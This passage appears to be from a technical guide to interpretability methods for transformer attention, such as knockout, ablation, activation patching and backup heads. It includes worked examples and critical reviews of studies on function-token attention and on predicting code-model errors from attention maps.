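There is less support for the broader claim that tokens matter in proportion to the attention they receive. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens. Replacing prepositions harmed predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested in OPT-1.3B, but at none of them in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

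The researchers then added a constant to the attention scores of all function tokens, in every layer and head. The largest constant raised the average weight on nearby function tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, but only two runs support that result.

Dangal and Shakya also measured how quickly average attention falls with distance, and found that this rate did not predict how well a model retrieved a fact from earlier in the text. They conclude that function tokens help through the information stored in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

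The intervention was crude. It changed useful and idle heads alike, so a gain in one head could have offset damage in another. Attention also increased only modestly. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to an unbiased token by 7.4, but the measured increase was far smaller. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that increase only at a distance of five tokens, while the lack of improvement they report was at distances of 40 to 90, where attention may have shifted less.

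## Testing whether the attended token matters

An attention map suggests that a head carries information from one token to another and that the prediction depends on this information. To test this, researchers change the input or the model's internals and measure the effect on the prediction. Replacing the attended token tests whether the model uses that token at all, and blocking one attention edge tests whether the information passes through that edge. Ablating a head tests whether the prediction depends on the head, and patching the head's output from one run into another tests whether the head carries the token's value.

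### Replacing the parent

The simplest test replaces the parent with another symbol and leaves every other token alone. When the transition table is known, the new prediction should match the table's entry for the new parent. If it does, the parent's value affects the prediction, but the test doesn't show which heads carry that value.

If nothing changes, the model may not be using the token, but it's also possible that the two symbols have similar rows in the table or that another token provides the same information. Checking only the most likely token can also hide an effect, because that token may stay the same while its lead over other tokens shrinks. Researchers often use the logit difference instead, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate tokens and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

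*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways of corrupting a token. One adds random noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors to the token's vector. The other replaces the token with a different one, so the input is still a normal sentence and there is a natural wrong answer for the logit difference. Noise is hard to calibrate. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than usual.

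### Blocking one edge

Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another while leaving the input unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes doing this in a single head by setting the attention score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), among others, describes it as zeroing the attention weight.

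Blocking a token before softmax also increases the weights on the other tokens, while zeroing its weight after softmax leaves them unchanged. In the first example of an attention map, row 4 had weights of 0.10, 0.76, 0.04 and 0.10. Setting the score for token 2 to minus infinity changes these to 0.42, 0, 0.17 and 0.42, so the other tokens contribute about four times as much as before. Zeroing the weight after softmax keeps the others at 0.10, 0.04 and 0.10, which weakens the head's output. If the prediction changes after the score is set to minus infinity, the cause could be the loss of token 2 or the amplification of the others. A useful control is to block an edge of similar weight to a non-parent token.

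*Map the Flow* (2025) scores a knockout by the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 scores −50%. A large fall that the control doesn't reproduce is evidence that the answer depended on the edge. If the probability stays the same, the information may have taken another route, perhaps through a different head or a position it had already been copied to.

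To close such detours, researchers often block a connection in several layers at once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocked attention to certain tokens in the last two layers of a small model, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) used a window of neighbouring layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked windows of four layers in every head, and blocked other kinds of edges in the same layers as controls. These tests show that information has to pass between two positions within those layers, but they do not test a particular head.

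### Removing a head's output

Ablation replaces everything the head passes on. A drop in performance shows that the model depended on something in that output, which need not be the parent's value. The result also depends on the replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen input.

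A variant in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) keeps the head but makes its attention weights uniform. This removes the pattern in the map but still lets the head pass on an average of its value vectors, so it comes closer to testing the map itself.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how much these choices differ. Suppose a component has the activation $a$ on one input and $a'$ on a partner input that calls for the opposite answer. Replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

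$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

The intact model has $\lambda = 1$. At 0 the component favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the partner's activation.

With $a = 6$ and $a' = 4$, a mean of 5 gives a dose of 0, so mean ablation removes exactly what distinguishes the two inputs. Zero ablation produces states that would not occur naturally. On the input with $a = 6$, it gives a dose of −5, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. On the partner input, where the activation is 4, it gives a dose of +5, which strengthens the original signal.

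Mean ablation is safer but not always neutral. If the two activations were 5.2 and 5.0, replacing the first with a mean of 5.0 would give a dose of −1, a complete swap. Resampling uses a value the component actually produces, but the dose varies between draws, so the researcher has to average over many. Kadem and Zheng warn that a failure after ablation may reflect an artificial internal state instead of the head's importance.

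### Heads with the right map but the wrong role

Some heads attend to the correct token without helping the prediction. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE using mean ablation, with ten random sets of heads from the same layers as controls. One task was the earlier sentence about Mary and John, in which the model must supply the name that hasn't been repeated.

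In Pythia, removing the five heads that most favoured the correct name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing random heads raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Xu suggests that earlier layers had already computed the answer and that these heads only read it. In OLMoE, removing the five heads with the same pattern lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads.

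In another task, the prompt contained the home cities of two people, and the model had to name one person's city. Five heads in Pythia attended to the correct city, but they gave the wrong city nearly as much weight. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded such heads and selected again, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. But in OLMo the same filter discarded the useful heads, so Xu recommends ablating each head separately.

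One of the effects barely showed up in accuracy. In OLMoE, removing five heads that attended to the repeated name in the first task changed accuracy by less than one point but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

It is also a mistake to dismiss a head because its attention map looks unremarkable. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used ablation to find an influential head that none of six measures had flagged.

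### Backup heads

A model may do well without a head because other components make up for the loss. In the small retrieval model described earlier, Xu removed each of the four important heads separately, and accuracy fell from 84% to between 60% and 83%. The four drops add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points, so testing one head at a time would have understated their importance by almost half.

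Those heads shared the work all along, whereas a backup head seems to contribute only after another head is removed. Researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 Small using the sentence about Mary and John. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer could make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

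Compensation also occurs outside narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and measured the effect across ordinary training text. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but on some prompts they overcorrected. Part of the repair came from the final rescaling of the residual stream, which enlarges everything that remains if removing a head makes the vector shorter. A few neurons also contributed by erasing less of the answer than usual.

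Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair needs no switching on. They model a later component's contribution to the answer as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If, for illustration, $\text{own} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.4$, the component contributes −0.1 in the intact model and 0.3 when $\lambda = 0$. A researcher who compared only those two runs would conclude that the component had changed from slightly harmful to helpful in response to the damage. The line also predicts a contribution of 0.1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, while a component that switches on at some threshold would probably deviate from the line.

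To test this, they varied the dose in four models that classified statements as true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. But their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and they chose components that promote or suppress words about truth, so the rule may not apply to the varied repairs that Rushing and Nanda saw.

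A small effect from removing one head doesn't show that the head does nothing in the intact model, because other parts of the model may compensate for its removal. A researcher can check for this by removing heads in groups or by patching.

### Patching the output between runs

Activation patching can test this with two inputs that differ in one token. If copying the head's output from one run into the other changes the prediction to the first run's answer, that output carries the difference between the inputs. This is more specific than ablation because we know in advance which answer the model should switch to.

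A negative patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of one prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden. Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a political leader, because those would behave the same way in both runs.

The copied vector comes from a real run, so it is less artificial than a vector of zeros. But the rest of the model still reflects the original input, so the combination may be one that no single input produces. Patching in both directions is a useful check, because a head that carries the token's value should move the prediction each way.

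### A protocol on a known graph

All these tests can run on the same sequences from the earlier hidden-lag task. In the task's four-symbol example, the favoured successor (B after A, C after B, A after C or D) has probability 0.4 and each other symbol has probability 0.2.

Suppose a model reads 128 tokens and predicts token 129. When the lag is 2, heads H and K in the last layer both put nearly all of row 128 on token 127, the parent of token 129. To find out whether H carries the parent's value:

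1. Generate a base sequence with a lag of 2 that ends in D, A, D. The parent is A, so the logit difference between B and C should be $\log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69$.
2. Make a second sequence that differs only in token 127, which is now B. The model should favour C, with a difference of −0.69.
3. As a control, take a sequence with a lag of 3 that also ends in D, A, D, and make the same replacement. Token 127 is at the same distance from the prediction but is no longer the parent. The parent is now token 126, a D, so the difference should be 0 before and after.
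4. In the base run, block H's edge to token 127. In separate runs, replace H's output with its mean and then with its output from step 2.
5. Repeat step 4 for K, the control head with a similar map, and then for both heads together.

If the control in step 3 changes the prediction, the model is probably reading a fixed position regardless of the lag. Token 127 is convenient to change because its only child in the base sequence is the token to be predicted. The change therefore leaves no child of the old value in the sequence and alters little of the evidence about the lag.

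The table gives the expected logit difference in three ideal cases, assuming that the two heads' contributions add up and that a head's mean output favours neither B nor C. A blocked head attends instead to tokens 126 and 128, which are both D and therefore also neutral.

| Change to the base run | Only H carries the value | Only K carries the value | Each carries half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
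| Replace token 127 with B | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Block H's edge to token 127 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Replace H's output with its mean | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Patch H | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Patch K | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Patch both | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When only K carries the value, H is correlated with the parent, but the prediction doesn't depend on H. This is true even though H's map is correct in every sequence and its output may contain the right symbol. The two maps and the effect of replacing the token look the same in all three cases, so only the tests on individual heads distinguish the cases. If patching both heads still left the difference at 0.69, the value would have to reach the prediction by another route.

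A backup head can hide H's effect from ablation but not from patching. Suppose K contributes only when H's output carries no clear symbol. Replacing H's output with its mean then leaves the difference at 0.69, because K takes over. Patching H gives −0.69, because H's output clearly carries B and K contributes nothing. When patching has a large effect and ablation has none, a backup head is the likely explanation.

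Even if patching H works, H may have read token 127's symbol from position 128 after an earlier layer copied it there. To check, the researcher can block H's edge to token 127 during the second run and patch H's resulting output into the base run. If the effect disappears, the symbol came through that edge.

Trained models won't give such exact numbers, so the researcher should average over many pairs of sequences and report how much the results vary.

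### Increasing attention instead of removing it

If attention to a token helps a prediction, increasing that attention might help further. In the July 2026 study described earlier, Dangal and Shakya tested this by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. They wanted to know whether these function tokens act as relays that keep earlier context available.

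The first tests replaced words in OPT-1.3B's input with line breaks, which can themselves affect a prediction. Replacing the prepositions within five tokens of a target word lowered the word's probability by 0.064, but replacing the same number of content words lowered it by 0.126. Without this control, the first drop could be mistaken for evidence that prepositions act as relays. Replacing prepositions had the larger effect only at longer distances, for example 0.094 against 0.063 at 50 tokens. Repeated runs sometimes differed by a factor of two.

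They then tried constants of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. With a constant of 2, average attention to function tokens five places back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24%). If the relay idea were right, this increase should have improved performance, especially at long range.

| Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement; the best change was +0.33 points |
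| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 points at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | worse, by up to 5.03 points |

OPT-1.3B, the model whose replacement results best fitted the relay idea, improved at short range and got worse at long range, the opposite of the prediction. The size of these changes is hard to interpret because Dangal and Shakya report them as changes in "degradation". Their formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance, and they don't define a separate measure of predictions for this experiment.

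Adding tokens had a clearer effect than adding attention. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, the probability of a word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random words. Dangal and Shakya explain that a new comma gets its own vector, which can collect information, while extra attention only draws more from existing vectors. But the random words were also inserted at random positions, so the location of the commas may account for some of the difference.

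The results count against a general rule that more attention to function tokens helps, but given the limits described earlier, they don't show that attention to any particular token is useless. Increasing attention is also a weak test of a head that already attends strongly to the parent. If the parent's weight is 0.90, adding 2 to its score raises the weight only to 0.985, whereas blocking the edge reduces it to 0.

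### Predicting errors from attention maps

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used attention maps to predict whether a model was about to make a mistake. They studied StarCoder2, a language model for code, in versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The models filled in missing parts of Java programs, such as names, numbers and line endings.

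The method treats each attention map as an image. A vision model called AP-MAE learned from 72 million maps by filling in hidden patches. The researchers then grouped each head's maps by similarity and recorded which group each head's map fell into for every prediction. A classifier used these records to judge whether the predicted token would be correct. Half of the predictions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 55% to 60% on names and text strings, and just over 70% on line endings in the largest model.

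This shows that the maps contain some information about errors, but not that the attention patterns cause the errors. An unusual piece of code could produce both an unusual map and a wrong answer. The classifier would then work even if the heads it relied on had no effect on the answer.

The researchers also intervened by setting to zero the outputs of the heads that ranked highest in influence on the classifier. Each test used 1,000 predictions that were originally correct and 1,000 that were incorrect. In the best case, for line endings in the largest model, the number of correct answers rose by 271, which is the reported gain of 13.6%. For text strings, the best gain in any of the three models was 112.

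Removing a few heads improved the results, regardless of whether the classifier had associated those heads with correct or incorrect answers. If that association showed what a head contributes, removing heads linked to correct answers should have made the results worse. The classifier was useful for finding heads that affect the result, but not for determining whether they helped or hurt.

The gain of 13.6% also depends on the equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose the intervention corrected 350 of the 1,000 errors and spoiled 79 of the 1,000 correct answers, for the same net gain of 271. At those rates, the accuracy of a model that is normally right 80% of the time would rise by only 0.7 points.

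When the researchers removed too many of the top-ranked heads, the models no longer gave any correct answers. For text strings in the smallest model, this happened after they removed 100 or 200 of its 720 heads, depending on which end of the ranking they used. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so removing a few heads ends the competition and removing many destroys the last working circuit. Zeroing so many outputs also creates very unnatural internal states, which could contribute to the collapse.

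Even the successful interventions tested whole heads, not the patterns in their attention maps. To test a pattern, the researchers would have to change a head's attention weights while keeping its value vectors fixed. Katzy and colleagues present AP-MAE as a way to choose heads for closer study, and say it identifies patterns without explaining the mechanisms behind them.
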